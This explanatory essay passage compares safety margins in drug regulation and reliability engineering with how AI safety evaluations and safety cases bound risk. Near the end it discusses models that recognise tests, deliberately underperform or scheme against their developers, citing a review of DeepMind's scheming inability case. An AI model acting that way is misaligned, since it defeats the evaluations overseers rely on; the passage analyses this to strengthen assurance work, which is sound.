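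Sometimes the cautious bound shows no benefit. In six trials of aspirin after a heart attack, the combined death rate on aspirin was estimated at 0.86 times the rate on placebo. But the largest trial had found more deaths on aspirin, and the interval for the combined estimate ran from 0.69 to 1.08. Because that interval included 1, which means no difference, the FDA concluded that companies could not use aspirin as the comparison drug for this purpose. A flat 50 percent discount on the estimated 14 percent reduction would still have credited aspirin with a 7 percent reduction, even though the effect might not exist.

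The share of the effect that a new drug must keep is more flexible. Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes* reports that the FDA did not provide a new definition of M2, the largest acceptable loss of effect, after companies complained that it was "vaguely" and "subjectively" defined. Heart trials commonly require a new drug to keep half the effect, partly because a stricter requirement would make the trials too large. Testing whether a drug keeps 60 percent of the effect instead of 50 would take about 56 percent more events. The FDA may also accept a trial that narrowly misses the requirement, or judge two trials together. One trial of the cancer drug Xeloda ruled out losing more than 39 percent of the older treatment's measured benefit, while another could only rule out losing more than 90 percent. The FDA relaxed its 50 percent criterion, and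 counted Xeloda's better tumour response rates and close similarity to the older drug as supporting evidence.

Careless work can let an inferior drug pass a non-inferiority trial. If patients in both groups forget to take their pills, the two drugs will look alike. In a placebo trial, the same carelessness would make a good drug more likely to fail. Many AI safety evaluations resemble non-inferiority trials in this respect, because badly written prompts or broken tools can make a dangerous model look safe. The FDA wants evidence that a non-inferiority trial could have detected a difference if there was one, and a positive control would provide that evidence in an AI evaluation.

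An AI developer also relies on constancy when it argues that a new model's safeguards are about as good as the previous model's. The old safeguards may have worked a year ago but fail against today's attackers. Small losses can also add up. If each of four successive models is allowed 10 percent more safeguard failures than the one before, the last can have 46 percent more than the original.

### Dividing the first dose by ten

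Before anyone has taken a new drug, the only evidence about a safe dose in a living body comes from animals. The FDA's *Estimating the Maximum Safe Starting Dose in Initial Clinical Trials for Therapeutics* (2005) sets out a calculation for trials in healthy adults. It starts with the highest dose that caused no significant increase in harmful effects in the animals. Suppose that for rats this is 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Small animals generally tolerate more per kilogram than people do, so researchers divide the rat dose by 6.2, a factor based on body surface area. They then divide by a safety factor, normally 10:

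50 / 6.2 / 10 = 0.8 mg/kg

A person who weighs 60 kilograms would get at most 48 milligrams.

The factor of 6.2 mainly corrects for a known difference between rats and people, and the factor of 10 is a discount for what remains unknown. People may be more sensitive to the drug than rats are, or absorb it differently, and they may have symptoms that rats can't report, such as headaches. Testing more rats would make the animal result more precise but wouldn't resolve these unknowns. An AI evaluator faces a similar gap between a practice hacking task and a real attack, and the tenfold factor is closer to what the evaluator needs for it than a confidence bound is.

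The correction is also somewhat cautious. For a set of cancer drugs, later analyses found that a different formula, which gives a smaller divisor, best matched the highest tolerable doses across species. For a 250-gram rat, the divisor would be about 3.9, and the equivalent human dose would be about 13 mg/kg instead of 8. The FDA kept the surface-area method partly because it leads to a lower starting dose. If researchers have tested several species and don't know which best predicts the effect on people, they use the one that gives the lowest human dose. If dogs tolerated 10 mg/kg, the equivalent human dose would be 10/1.8, or 5.6 mg/kg, so researchers would use the dog result instead of the rat result, and the starting dose would fall to 0.56 mg/kg.

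The conversion from animal to human doses is better supported than the tenfold factor. In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers compared toxic doses of cancer drugs in animals and people and found that they corresponded well after adjusting for body surface area. The FDA describes the tenfold factor only as "a historically accepted value", and cites no study that tested whether 10 was better than 5 or 20. A proper test would compare the calculated starting doses of many drugs with the doses that people turned out to tolerate, and count how often each factor would have been too small.

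Researchers can change the safety factor of 10, but they must explain why, especially if they lower it. The FDA suggests a larger factor if the animals died without explanation, suffered irreversible damage or showed no warning signs before becoming seriously ill, or if the drug acts on a target that nobody has tried in people. A smaller one may be enough for a drug from a familiar class, if its side effects are reversible and easy to monitor. The size of the change is "largely a matter of judgment". In an example from FDA slides, a company proposed a starting dose of 100 milligrams when the rat data implied a human equivalent of about 400. The company justified the factor of 4 by pointing to a familiar class of drug, animal studies much longer than the planned trial, and side effects that doctors could monitor and reverse.

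The same slides describe a trial in which all six healthy volunteers who received the drug became acutely ill, even though the safety factor was greater than 10. The FDA criticizes the researchers for dosing all six at the same time. The factor was too small for that drug, but dosing one volunteer and waiting could have spared the other five, even without anyone knowing the right factor.

A crude safety factor is easier to accept for a first dose than for a final decision. If a factor of 10 is too cautious, researchers can raise the dose in later steps and lose only some time. An AI developer could similarly apply a large discount to early test results, release the model to a small group and relax the discount as evidence comes in. This wouldn't work if the developer published the model's weights, because it couldn't take them back.

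### Counting past patients at less than full weight

Sometimes a company has too few patients for a convincing trial but plenty of data on similar people. Trials in children are a common case, because adults have often taken the drug already. An analyst can use those data through Bayesian statistics, describing what was known before the trial as a probability distribution, called the prior, and updating it with the new results.

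A power prior reduces the influence of the old data by raising their contribution to a power, a, between 0 and 1:

updated belief ∝ starting belief × likelihood of new data × (likelihood of old data)^a

When the data are simple counts, each past patient counts as a fraction *a* of a new patient. Suppose 120 of 200 adults improved on a drug in past trials, and 20 of 50 children improved in a new one. If *a* is 0.25, the adults count as 50 patients, 30 of whom improved. Adding the children gives 50 improvements among 100 patients. The next table leaves out the control groups and assumes a starting belief that carries almost no information.

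| Weight on adult data | Adults count as | Estimated improvement rate in children | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 patients | 40% | ±14 points |
| 0.25 | 50 patients | 50% | ±10 points |
| 0.5 | 100 patients | 53% | ±8 points |
| 1 | 200 patients | 56% | ±6 points |

A power prior moves the estimate towards the old data, by an amount that depends on the weight. Unlike a carbon deduction, it doesn't automatically make the estimate more cautious. If the true rate in children is 40 percent, any weight above 0 makes the drug look better than it is, and a higher weight also makes the analyst more confident in the wrong answer.

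The FDA's draft *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (January 2026) explains that without a discount, the adult results would often meet the usual criteria for success by themselves, so the trial in children could hardly change the conclusion. The draft doesn't recommend a standard weight. Companies must justify theirs by showing how relevant and reliable the old data are, including any differences in patients, outcomes or standard care. They should also report the "effective sample size", the number of new patients that the prior is worth, and repeat the analysis with other reasonable priors. In the example, the estimate ranged from 40 to 56 percent, which would show a reviewer that the conclusion depended heavily on the weight.

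The draft also covers dynamic discounting, which reduces the weight given to old data when new results disagree with them. This partly protects against irrelevant data, but the company has to specify how to measure disagreement and how fast the weight should fall. A simple version mixes two priors, one based on the old data and one with little information, with starting weights that reflect how likely the old data are to apply.

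Dynamic discounting works only if the new data can reveal a disagreement with the old data. Suppose an AI developer's previous safeguards blocked all of 3,000 harmful requests, and its new ones block all of 300. With a fixed weight of 0.1, the old requests count as 300, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.5 percent. Because both scores are perfect, a dynamic method might count nearly all 3,300 requests, which would lower the bound to about 0.1 percent. But if the new safeguards fail on 1 in 200 requests, they have a 22 percent chance of blocking all 300. In that case, the old and new results would agree, but the bound would be about a fifth of the true failure rate.

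The FDA has already accepted data borrowed from an earlier trial. In 2022 it approved Rebyota, a treatment that prevents repeat gut infections, after a late-stage trial whose main analysis included the earlier results. RAPS reports that the trade group BIO asked the FDA to go further and treat Bayesian methods as a general way of weighing evidence. BIO also objected to the draft's emphasis on cases where ordinary trials are hard to run.

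### Plans, randomisation and outside review

| Device | Doubt it covers | How the FDA or company sets its size |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound below 1.8 or 1.3 | Sampling error in the new drug's trials | Formula, compared with a published limit |
| Cautious bound on an old drug's effect | Sampling error in past trials | Formula |
| Further cut to the old drug's effect | Whether the past effect still holds | Judgement about specific differences |
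| Share of the effect that a new drug must keep | None; it limits how much benefit patients can lose | Clinical judgement, often half |
| Tenfold safety factor | Whether animal results apply to people | Default of 10, changed with reasons |
| Power prior | Whether past patients resemble new ones | Weight justified case by case before the trial |

Companies could easily get around all of these numbers if they could choose them after seeing the results. If a useless drug has a 2.5 percent chance of passing any one analysis, a company that tries ten independent analyses and reports the best has a 22 percent chance of passing. The FDA therefore expects companies to fix the non-inferiority margin before the trial, and doesn't accept one that a company chooses after failing to show that its drug is better. It also tells companies to put the full prior in the trial's written plan, and says they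 should sometimes decide how to borrow from earlier trials before they see those trials' results.

Before testing a model, an AI developer could already file its list of tasks, elicitation budget, grading rules and discount with an outside body. Some developers publish thresholds in advance, but they can still revise them or choose their safety margins later. A drug company can change its plan too, but regulators would want to know why and whether it had seen any results.

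Randomisation guards against bias in who gets the drug. If doctors chose, they might give it to healthier patients, and no confidence interval would reveal the mistake. Assigning patients at random makes the groups similar on average, even in ways that nobody has measured. AI researchers can do the same when they study whether a model helps novices with a dangerous task, by choosing at random who gets the model. Randomisation is less useful for most tests of a model's own abilities or safeguards, because they have no groups to compare. Those tests need prompts that resemble real use, just as drug trials need participants who resemble the patients who will take the drug. Randomisation within a trial doesn't ensure that resemblance, so the FDA has to ask separately for enough elderly patients and patients with kidney disease.

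Medical trials also often hide who received which drug. Under the 2008 diabetes guidance, an independent committee that didn't know which treatment each patient had taken decided whether reported heart attacks and strokes were genuine. AI evaluators could similarly hide from graders which model or safeguard produced an answer. Unlike a drug, though, a model may behave differently because it is being tested, and evaluators can't reliably hide the test from it.

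Drug regulation and AI safety differ most in outside review. For diabetes drugs, the FDA asked for the complete data sets so that it could verify the analysis, and for complex Bayesian trials it asks for the computer code as well. It can refuse approval if it isn't satisfied. METR and the UK AI Security Institute test frontier models, but neither has the FDA's power to stop a product from going on sale. The EU code requires a report before release but doesn't require approval.

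## How reliability engineers bound failure rates

Engineers who certify the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor have much the same problem as the AI developer whose safeguards blocked all 300 harmful requests. They may test a system for months without seeing a failure, then have to decide how low a failure rate they can claim. They can use a formula to calculate the lowest rate the tests support. They also have to allow for the chance that something was wrong with the tests, and that allowance is harder to calculate.

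### Counting tests without a failure

A reactor protection system acts only when the reactor gets into a dangerous state. Engineers therefore measure its reliability as a probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails on a randomly chosen occasion when the reactor needs it. If the system passes n independent tests without a failure, they can claim with confidence C that this probability is below p, provided that:

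n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

To claim a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 with 99 percent confidence, reliability engineers need 46,050 tests with no failures, which is ln(0.01) / ln(0.9999) rounded up. At 95 percent confidence they need 29,956, close to the 30,000 that the rule of three gives.

| Claimed probability of failure | Clean tests for 95% confidence | Clean tests for 99% confidence | Time for 99%, at ten minutes a test |
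|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | 3 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 32 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 320 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 | 8.8 years |

Each failure means engineers need many more tests to support the same claim. To support a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 with 99 percent confidence, they need about 66,000 tests if the system fails once and about 84,000 if it fails twice.

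Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, give rounded versions of these figures and warn that developers often misuse them. Some developers add up their trouble-free operating hours and expect to read a reliability level from the total. The arithmetic rests on the same assumptions as the bound for the 300 requests. One of these is stricter than it looks, because it requires the inputs in future use to have exactly the same distribution as those in the record.

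Even a small difference between the distribution of inputs in the operating record and in new use can make the record a poor guide to the failure rate. In some critical software, a particular combination of inputs switches on a maintenance mode, in which the software stops doing its normal job. Maintainers leave this mode out of the operating record because it isn't normal use. If a new customer's equipment produces that combination once in 1,000 uses, the software will fail once in 1,000 uses, even if the record contains a million clean runs.

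Developers may also not know what their software depends on. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a team that had tried to avoid any dependence on GPS signals and assured assessors that its software didn't use them. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly. AI evaluators also face attackers who change their requests in response to the safeguards, so no fixed set of prompts can match the distribution of future attacks.

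### Failure rates too low to test

Some systems need failure rates far below anything in the table. For civil aircraft, the usual requirement is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this requirement is reasonable. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that meets it would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

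They then calculate what failure-free running can show. Suppose software runs for t₀ hours without failing, and the observers started with no opinion about its failure rate. The probability that it survives another t hours is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so a thousand hours without failure give an even chance of another thousand. For an even chance of a billion more, the observers would first need to see a billion hours without failure, which is about 114,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

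Observers can reach a stronger conclusion only if they start with strong beliefs. In another of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the observers test a system for 1,000 hours and want to conclude that it has an even chance of running for a million hours before its first failure. To reach that conclusion, they essentially have to believe it before they start testing.

Other kinds of evidence can't establish such low failure rates either. Debugging gives diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. In one command and control system, testing 12 times as long made the estimated time between failures only 3.7 times as long. A company's track record gives limited reassurance. If its last ten products all met the requirement, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will is 11/12. A mathematical proof applies to a formal description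 of the software and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that nobody had a way to validate such low failure rates for complex software, even by combining all of this evidence.

The same arithmetic applies to the top claim of an AI safety case. Buhl and colleagues use an illustrative limit of one catastrophe in ten million years. To support that limit directly at 95 percent confidence, a developer would need about 30 million years of operation without a catastrophe.

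### The 70 percent bound for components

Engineers have more data when they estimate the failure rate of a motor or a valve, because they can count failures across many similar parts. IEC 61508 is the international standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511 covers their use in process plants such as refineries. IEC 61511 requires safety calculations to use an upper bound on each failure rate, with at least 70 percent confidence. ART uses the same confidence level for carbon credits.

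The 61508 Association's *Reliability and Availability* (2024) gives the example of four motors that ran for five years and had two failures between them. The best estimate is 2/20, or 0.1 failures per motor per year. To get the bound, engineers look up a value of the chi-squared distribution, a standard statistical curve, using 2 × (2 + 1) = 6 degrees of freedom. At 70 percent the value is 7.231, and the bound is:

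7.231 / (2 × 20) = 0.181 failures a year

The allowance is therefore 81 percent of the best estimate. It shrinks with more data, and it still works when there are no failures.

| Failures and running time | Best estimate, per year | 70% upper bound | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in 20 motor-years | 0 | 0.060 | 0.150 |
| 2 in 20 motor-years | 0.100 | 0.181 | 0.315 |
| 20 in 200 motor-years | 0.100 | 0.116 | 0.145 |

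Kenexis, a safety consultancy, describes the 70 percent bound as a boundary that the analyst is confident the true rate won't cross. That description is generous, because the true rate will be above the bound about 30 percent of the time. The 61508 Association doesn't explain why the figure is 70 rather than 60 or 80. It says that industrial databases tend to overstate failure rates, because they often include failures not caused by random faults in the part. But it also says that failure rates often vary by a factor of three in either direction, depending on the supplier and plant conditions, which is more than an allowance of 16 or even 81 percent would cover.

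The standards have also required spare equipment to allow for uncertain failure rates. Wolters Kluwer's *Functional Safety* (2017), summarising a paper by the engineer Mirek Generowicz, explains that the first edition of IEC 61511 set minimum levels of redundancy for this reason. For a thousandfold reduction in risk, a plant generally needed three shut-off valves in a row. Many plants fitted only two, because a third valve cost more and made accidental shutdowns more likely. The second edition accepts two valves if the company has better evidence for its failure rates.

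Extra valves help only if they fail separately. Suppose each valve fails on 2 percent of demands. If the failures are independent, two valves both fail on 0.04 percent of demands. If a tenth of each valve's failures have a cause that affects every valve, both fail on (0.9 × 0.02)² + 0.1 × 0.02, or 0.23 percent, of demands. A third valve lowers this only to 0.20 percent.

Analog Devices' *How to Change the Confidence Level of Your Reliability Predictions* notes that some clauses of IEC 61508 require 90 percent confidence instead of 70. One of these clauses covers parts that a company wants to approve based on past use. The 61508 Association interprets the 90 percent as a two-sided interval, which leaves a 5 percent chance that the part is worse than the company assumed. A one-sided bound would leave a 10 percent chance. For the motors with two failures, the two-sided interpretation gives 0.315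 failures a year and the one-sided gives 0.266. A published discount rule needs to specify whether its confidence level is one-sided or two-sided.

### A-basis and B-basis strengths

Aircraft designers apply a stricter convention to the strength of materials. Pieces of the same alloy vary in strength, so a designer who relied on the average would find that about half the pieces were too weak. US airworthiness rules for large aircraft set two levels, which engineers call A-basis and B-basis:

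- If one part carries the load and its failure would destroy the integrity of the structure, at least 99 percent of parts must be stronger than the design value (A-basis).
- If other parts would safely take over the load, 90 percent is enough (B-basis).

The designer must have 95 percent confidence in either case. The 99 or 90 percent allows for variation between parts, and the 95 percent allows for the limited number of specimens tested. More testing reduces only the second allowance.

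Suppose tests give an average strength of 500 megapascals with a standard deviation of 15, and strengths follow a bell curve. The design values would be:

| Specimens tested | B-basis, in megapascals | A-basis, in megapascals |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 465 | 440 |
| 30 | 473 | 454 |
| 100 | 477 | 460 |
| Unlimited | 481 | 465 |

Going from 10 specimens to 100 raises the A-basis value by 20 megapascals, but going from 100 to infinity adds only about 5 more. A designer who doesn't trust that strengths follow a bell curve can use the strength of the weakest specimen instead, but needs at least 29 specimens for a B-basis value and 299 for an A-basis value. By the same calculation, it takes 299 tests without a failure to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100.

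The choice between the two levels depends on what happens if the part breaks. An AI regulator could similarly ask for stronger evidence about a safeguard that is the only barrier to a catastrophe than about one with an independent backup.

A safety margin on a beam's strength works because engineers know what makes beams fail. A beam that withstands a stress of 460 megapascals will normally withstand 400. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software has no comparable measure of stress. It fails on specific combinations of events, so passing a hard test doesn't guarantee that it will pass an apparently easier one. AI models can also fail at apparently easier tasks than ones they have passed. For example, they have trouble counting objects in pictures.

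### The floor set by residual doubt

None of these bounds allows for the chance that the argument behind them is wrong. Suppose an assessor is sure with probability 1 − x that a system's failure rate is at most y. With the remaining probability x, the assessor has no idea how bad the system is and assumes that it always fails. The chance that it fails on the next demand is then at most:

(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

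If the residual doubt x is 5 percent and y is 1 percent, the bound is 0.05 + 0.01 − 0.0005, or 5.95 percent. A developer can try to lower the bound by testing more, which reduces y, or by finding evidence that reduces x.

| Residual doubt, x | Failure rate if the argument is right, y | Bound on the chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 5.95% |
| 5% | 0.01% | 5.01% |
| 5% | 0% | 5% |
| 2.5% | 1% | 3.48% |
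| 0.1% | 1% | 1.10% |

In the first three rows, no test result can bring the bound below 5 percent if more testing can't reduce x. Halving the doubt lowers the bound more than eliminating every failure covered by y. An assessor would have to be more than 99.99 percent sure of the whole argument to support a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 this way.

The assumption that the system always fails when the argument is wrong is often too pessimistic. If the assessor could justify a 20% limit on the failure rate in that case, the bound in the first row would be 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95%. That limit would need its own evidence.

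### Conservative Bayesian inference

Passing 46,050 tests can supply some of that evidence, because it rules out a system that always fails. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, lets an assessor calculate how much doubt the tests remove without inventing detailed beliefs.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses the example of software that must fail on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands. Its developers aimed for 1 in 100,000, and the assessor is 75 percent sure that they succeeded. An ordinary Bayesian analysis would need a complete prior, with a probability for every range of failure rates. The assessor has no evidence for that much detail, so the calculation uses the 75 percent as its only belief.

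The assessor then considers every prior that fits this belief and finds the one that gives the least confidence after the tests. That prior puts the whole 75 percent at exactly 1 in 100,000, because any lower failure rate would make a clean run more likely. It puts the other 25 percent just above 1 in 10,000, because the lowest failure rates that break the requirement are the most likely to produce a clean run.

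The last step is to update this worst prior on the results. After n clean tests, the assessor's confidence that the software meets the requirement is:

0.75 × 0.99999^n / (0.75 × 0.99999^n + 0.25 × 0.9999^n)

The next table shows why the search matters. All three priors fit the assessor's belief, and all three assessors have seen 10,000 clean tests.

| Where the 75% sits | Where the 25% sits | Confidence after 10,000 clean tests |
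|---|---|---|
| Never fails | 1 in 1,000 | 99.998% |
| Never fails | Just above 1 in 10,000 | 89.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | Just above 1 in 10,000 | 88.1% |

An assessor who simply assumed that bad software fails once in 1,000 demands would be almost certain after 10,000 clean tests. Under the worst prior, the assessor would need about 38,850 to reach 99 percent confidence. The number also depends a good deal on the starting belief, and an assessor who began only 25 percent sure would need about 63,000.

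Earlier work had mostly solved special cases of the method. Salako and Muhammad (2025) give a general solution in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. An assessor divides the possible failure rates into any number of ranges, states a probability for each, and then sees any number of successes and failures. The solution gives the lowest probability that the software will handle a chosen number of future demands without failing.

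In one example, the assessor wants about 99 percent confidence that the software will handle the next 46 demands. Under a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, 4,602 demands without a failure are enough. Salako and Muhammad then keep only the probabilities this prior gives to three ranges of failure rates: below 1 in a million, between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000.

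| Failures seen | Total demands needed, uniform prior | Total demands needed, worst prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 |

If no failures occur, the assessor needs ten times as many demands under the worst prior as under the uniform prior, even though the two priors agree on all three probabilities. The uniform prior puts most of its probability on very high failure rates, which a few hundred failure-free tests rule out. The worst prior puts nearly all of its probability on a failure rate of about 1 in 4,200. Software with that failure rate can often pass thousands of tests, but it still has roughly a 1 percent chance of failing in the next 46 demands.

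Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work showing that after a developer fixes a fault, it is more cautious to keep the failure in the count and assume the fix changed nothing than to start counting again from zero. An AI developer who patches a safeguard after one successful attack, reruns the same test and counts only the new results makes the less cautious choice.

### When the tests are correlated

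The calculations so far assume that test results are independent. But software often fails in bursts, for example when one failure corrupts its memory or bad weather keeps an aircraft's control system under strain. Salako and Zhao use a model with one extra number, the probability that one failure is followed by another. If this is higher than the ordinary failure rate, the results are positively correlated.

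In the extreme case, either every test in a series fails or none does, so a run of successes of any length is hardly more informative than a single success. A faulty test program that never reports failures would also produce an unbroken run of successes.

Suppose the assessor who was 75 percent sure of the software also has a 1 percent suspicion that the tests are positively correlated. The worst prior puts that 1 percent on software that just misses the requirement and whose tests all pass or all fail together. Adding this to the formula gives:

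| Clean tests | Confidence if tests are independent | Confidence with a 1% suspicion of correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 88.1% | 87.3% |
| 55,000 | 99.8% | 97.5% |
| 100,000 | 99.996% | 96.5% |
| 300,000 | Over 99.999% | 78.9% |

With the suspicion included, confidence peaks at about 97.5 percent and then falls as more tests succeed. This happens because, in the worst prior, even the good software fails once in 100,000 demands, so it would probably fail at least once in 300,000 tests. A run that long without a failure starts to look like evidence that the tests can't fail.

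Salako and Zhao report that the bound can be sensitive to doubt about whether the tests are independent. In one example, the 99 percent upper bound on the failure rate after 100,000 clean tests is 0.0047 percent if the tests are assumed to be independent. Allowing a 0.35 percent probability that they are positively correlated raises the bound to 10 percent, about 2,000 times higher.

The result is less extreme if the software might be perfect, because perfect software can also produce an endless clean run. An assessor with the same 1 percent suspicion who is 75 percent sure that the software has no faults would approach 98.7 percent confidence but never exceed it. Being 75 percent sure may be reasonable for a reactor protection system with simple code, but it is not reasonable for a large language model.

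A few failures can even help, because they show that the tests can detect failures. An AI evaluator can get the same reassurance from a positive control, without needing the model under test to fail. Evaluation awareness is a particularly bad way for tests to miss failures, because a model that recognises every test may pass them all for a single reason.

### Caps on claims for software

British nuclear regulators deal with some of these doubts by limiting the reliability a company can claim, even if its calculations support a higher figure. Under the Office for Nuclear Regulation's safety assessment principles, companies should not generally claim a common-cause failure rate better than 1 in 100,000 demands for a simple system. The limit may be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000 for a complex or novel one. The usual limit for a single computer-based protection system is about 1 in 10,000.

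Common causes of failure matter so much for software because every copy of a program has the same faults. A reactor may have four computers that check the same sensors, which protects it if one breaks. But if all four run the same faulty program, they can all fail on the same demand.

The cap leads companies to add a different kind of protection. According to Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, protection at the Sizewell B power station in England was allowed to fail on no more than 1 in 10 million demands. A single computer-based system capped at 1 in 10,000 can't meet that requirement, so the station also has a hard-wired system that doesn't use software. If the second system failed once in 1,000 demands, independently of the first, both would fail together once in 10 million. But if a shared cause disabled both once in 100,000 demands, the combined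 failure rate couldn't be lower than that.

A cap weakens only the claims that are stronger than the cap, whereas a percentage discount weakens every claim. With a cap of 1 in 10,000, a company that can show a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 gets full credit, while one whose tests support 1 in a million is credited with only 1 in 10,000, a bound 100 times weaker. A cap makes sense when the main doubt is one that more testing can't reduce. A regulator worried about evaluation awareness might refuse to credit any test with a bound below 0.1 percent, however many prompts the developer had run without a failure.

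The disadvantage of a cap is that a company gets no credit for evidence that would justify going beyond it. Littlewood and Strigini deny that their 1993 paper proposed a limit of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000, though other writers often cite it as the source of one. They call it "absurd" to apply the same limits to every system. Some nuclear protection software could in principle be a few lines of code, while air traffic control involves huge networks of programs. They also note that faster computers have made far more tests practical, so doubts about the test equipment and the program that judges the results now matter more than the number of tests.

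This suggests a cap should depend on the quality of the test set-up and the complexity of the system. Regulators could base the cap on data if they knew how often systems that had passed a given kind of assessment later turned out worse than claimed. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that the industry had missed its chance to collect such records over the previous 20 years. Nobody had counted how often a property that engineers had "proved" about a program turned out to be false.

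## How doubts and cautious assumptions combine

A confidence bound or a cap applies to a single claim, but a safety case rests on many. If 20 independent claims must all hold and reviewers are 95 percent sure of each, they should be only 36 percent sure of the whole case. Conversely, an analyst who multiplies several inputs and picks a pessimistic value for each can end up with a result far more pessimistic than anyone intended.

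### Adding up doubts

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby set out a framework for building and judging safety cases in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). Reviewers first check that each claim follows from the claims beneath it. They then look for "defeaters", reasons a claim or a step might be wrong. They estimate confidence, meaning the probability that a claim is true, only after dealing with these defeaters.

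The framework originally offered two ways to calculate confidence in a claim that depends on several others:

- The product method multiplies the confidence in each supporting claim.
- The sum of doubts method subtracts each confidence from 100 percent to get a doubt, adds the doubts together, and subtracts the total from 100 percent.

If two supporting claims are independent and each has 90 percent confidence, the confidence that both are true is their product, 81 percent. Adding the doubts instead gives 80 percent, which is the lowest confidence possible however the claims are related, and is exact when the two are never false together. If they were always false together, confidence would be 90 percent.

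Barrett and colleagues applied both methods to part of the hacking template by Goemans and colleagues. The claim was that the developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. This requires monitoring to detect the attack within one day, staff to update the safety case within the next five, and the company to switch the model off within one more. Each of these three claims has its own evidence and a side-claim, which is a condition that must hold for the evidence to count. The step that joins the claims also has a side-claim, so there are seven components.

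With made-up but plausible inputs, confidence in the three claims was 48, 81 and 56 percent. The product method gave about 20 percent confidence overall. The other method, which adds up the doubts, gave zero because they totaled more than 100 percent. To reach 95 percent confidence overall, each of the seven components needed about 99.3 percent confidence under both methods, or roughly a 1 in 140 chance of being wrong. Barrett and colleagues think that would be very hard to achieve, especially for claims about the future, and these seven components are a small part of the full case.

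The next table applies the product method to longer arguments.

| Components that must all hold | Overall confidence at 95% each | Overall confidence at 99% each | Needed in each for 95% overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 70% | 93% | 99.3% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% | 99.7% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% | 99.9% |

Both methods penalise thoroughness, because a developer that notices a missing assumption and adds it to the case lowers its own score. Countries could similarly gain carbon credits by omitting sources of error. Assurance 2.0 lets assessors raise the result by hand to reward a more detailed argument, but Barrett and colleagues point out that these adjustments are subjective and make cases harder to compare.

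Doubts also carry over from one company's safety case to another's. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) works through the example of a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for its robots. Such a company's safety case needs to include one for the model, but AI developers don't currently supply these.

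### When separate arguments help

Confidence in a claim can rise if several arguments support it. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives the example of a program that must contain no unreachable code. Testing makes the assessors 95 percent sure of this, and a separate analysis of the code makes them 90 percent sure. If the two methods fail independently, the chance that both are wrong is 5 percent × 10 percent, or 0.5 percent, so the assessors can be 99.5 percent sure.

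Assessors also have to be confident that the methods are independent. If they are 90 percent sure of that, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply again, by 0.9, and get about 89.5 percent, which is lower than the 95 percent from testing alone. This seems too harsh, because the assessors would still have that 95 percent even if the second method added nothing.

Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend multiplying confidences or adding up doubts for general use, because both methods give very low confidence for almost any argument. They now choose a calculation based on how the supporting claims relate to each other.

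| How the claims relate | Calculation | Confidence in the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| All must hold, and nobody knows how they are related | Sum of doubts | 55% |
| All must hold, and they are independent | Product | 61% |
| All must hold, and each makes the next more likely | 90% × 89% × 95% | 76% |
| Each covers a separate, equally important part of the problem | Average | 85% |
| All support the conclusion, but the weaker ones add nothing new | Highest value | 90% |
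| All support the conclusion independently | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

The same three numbers can therefore justify anything from 55 to 99.7 percent. A developer that wants a better score could claim that its arguments are independent, so reviewers would have to check that claim at least as carefully as the numbers. The new method also doesn't strengthen the seven-day claim. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that multiplying was correct there, because each stage depends on the one before it.

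Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro aims to show that the model can't cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. DeepMind argued that a scheming model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and an awareness of its own situation, and that tests showed the model lacked both. Lacking either one would be enough, so each line of argument might seem to protect the safety case if the other fails.

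Suppose reviewers think each of two sets of tests has a 20 percent chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that both sets are wrong is 4 percent. But a model that deliberately underperformed could make both wrong. If half of each 20 percent comes from that possibility, the chance that both are wrong is 0.1 + 0.9 × (0.1/0.9)², or about 11 percent.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) raises this problem among others. The six reviewers spent about a day a week on the case for three months. They found no proof ruling out that the model had underperformed on purpose, and they judged the stealth tests to be less independent than one might assume from their number.

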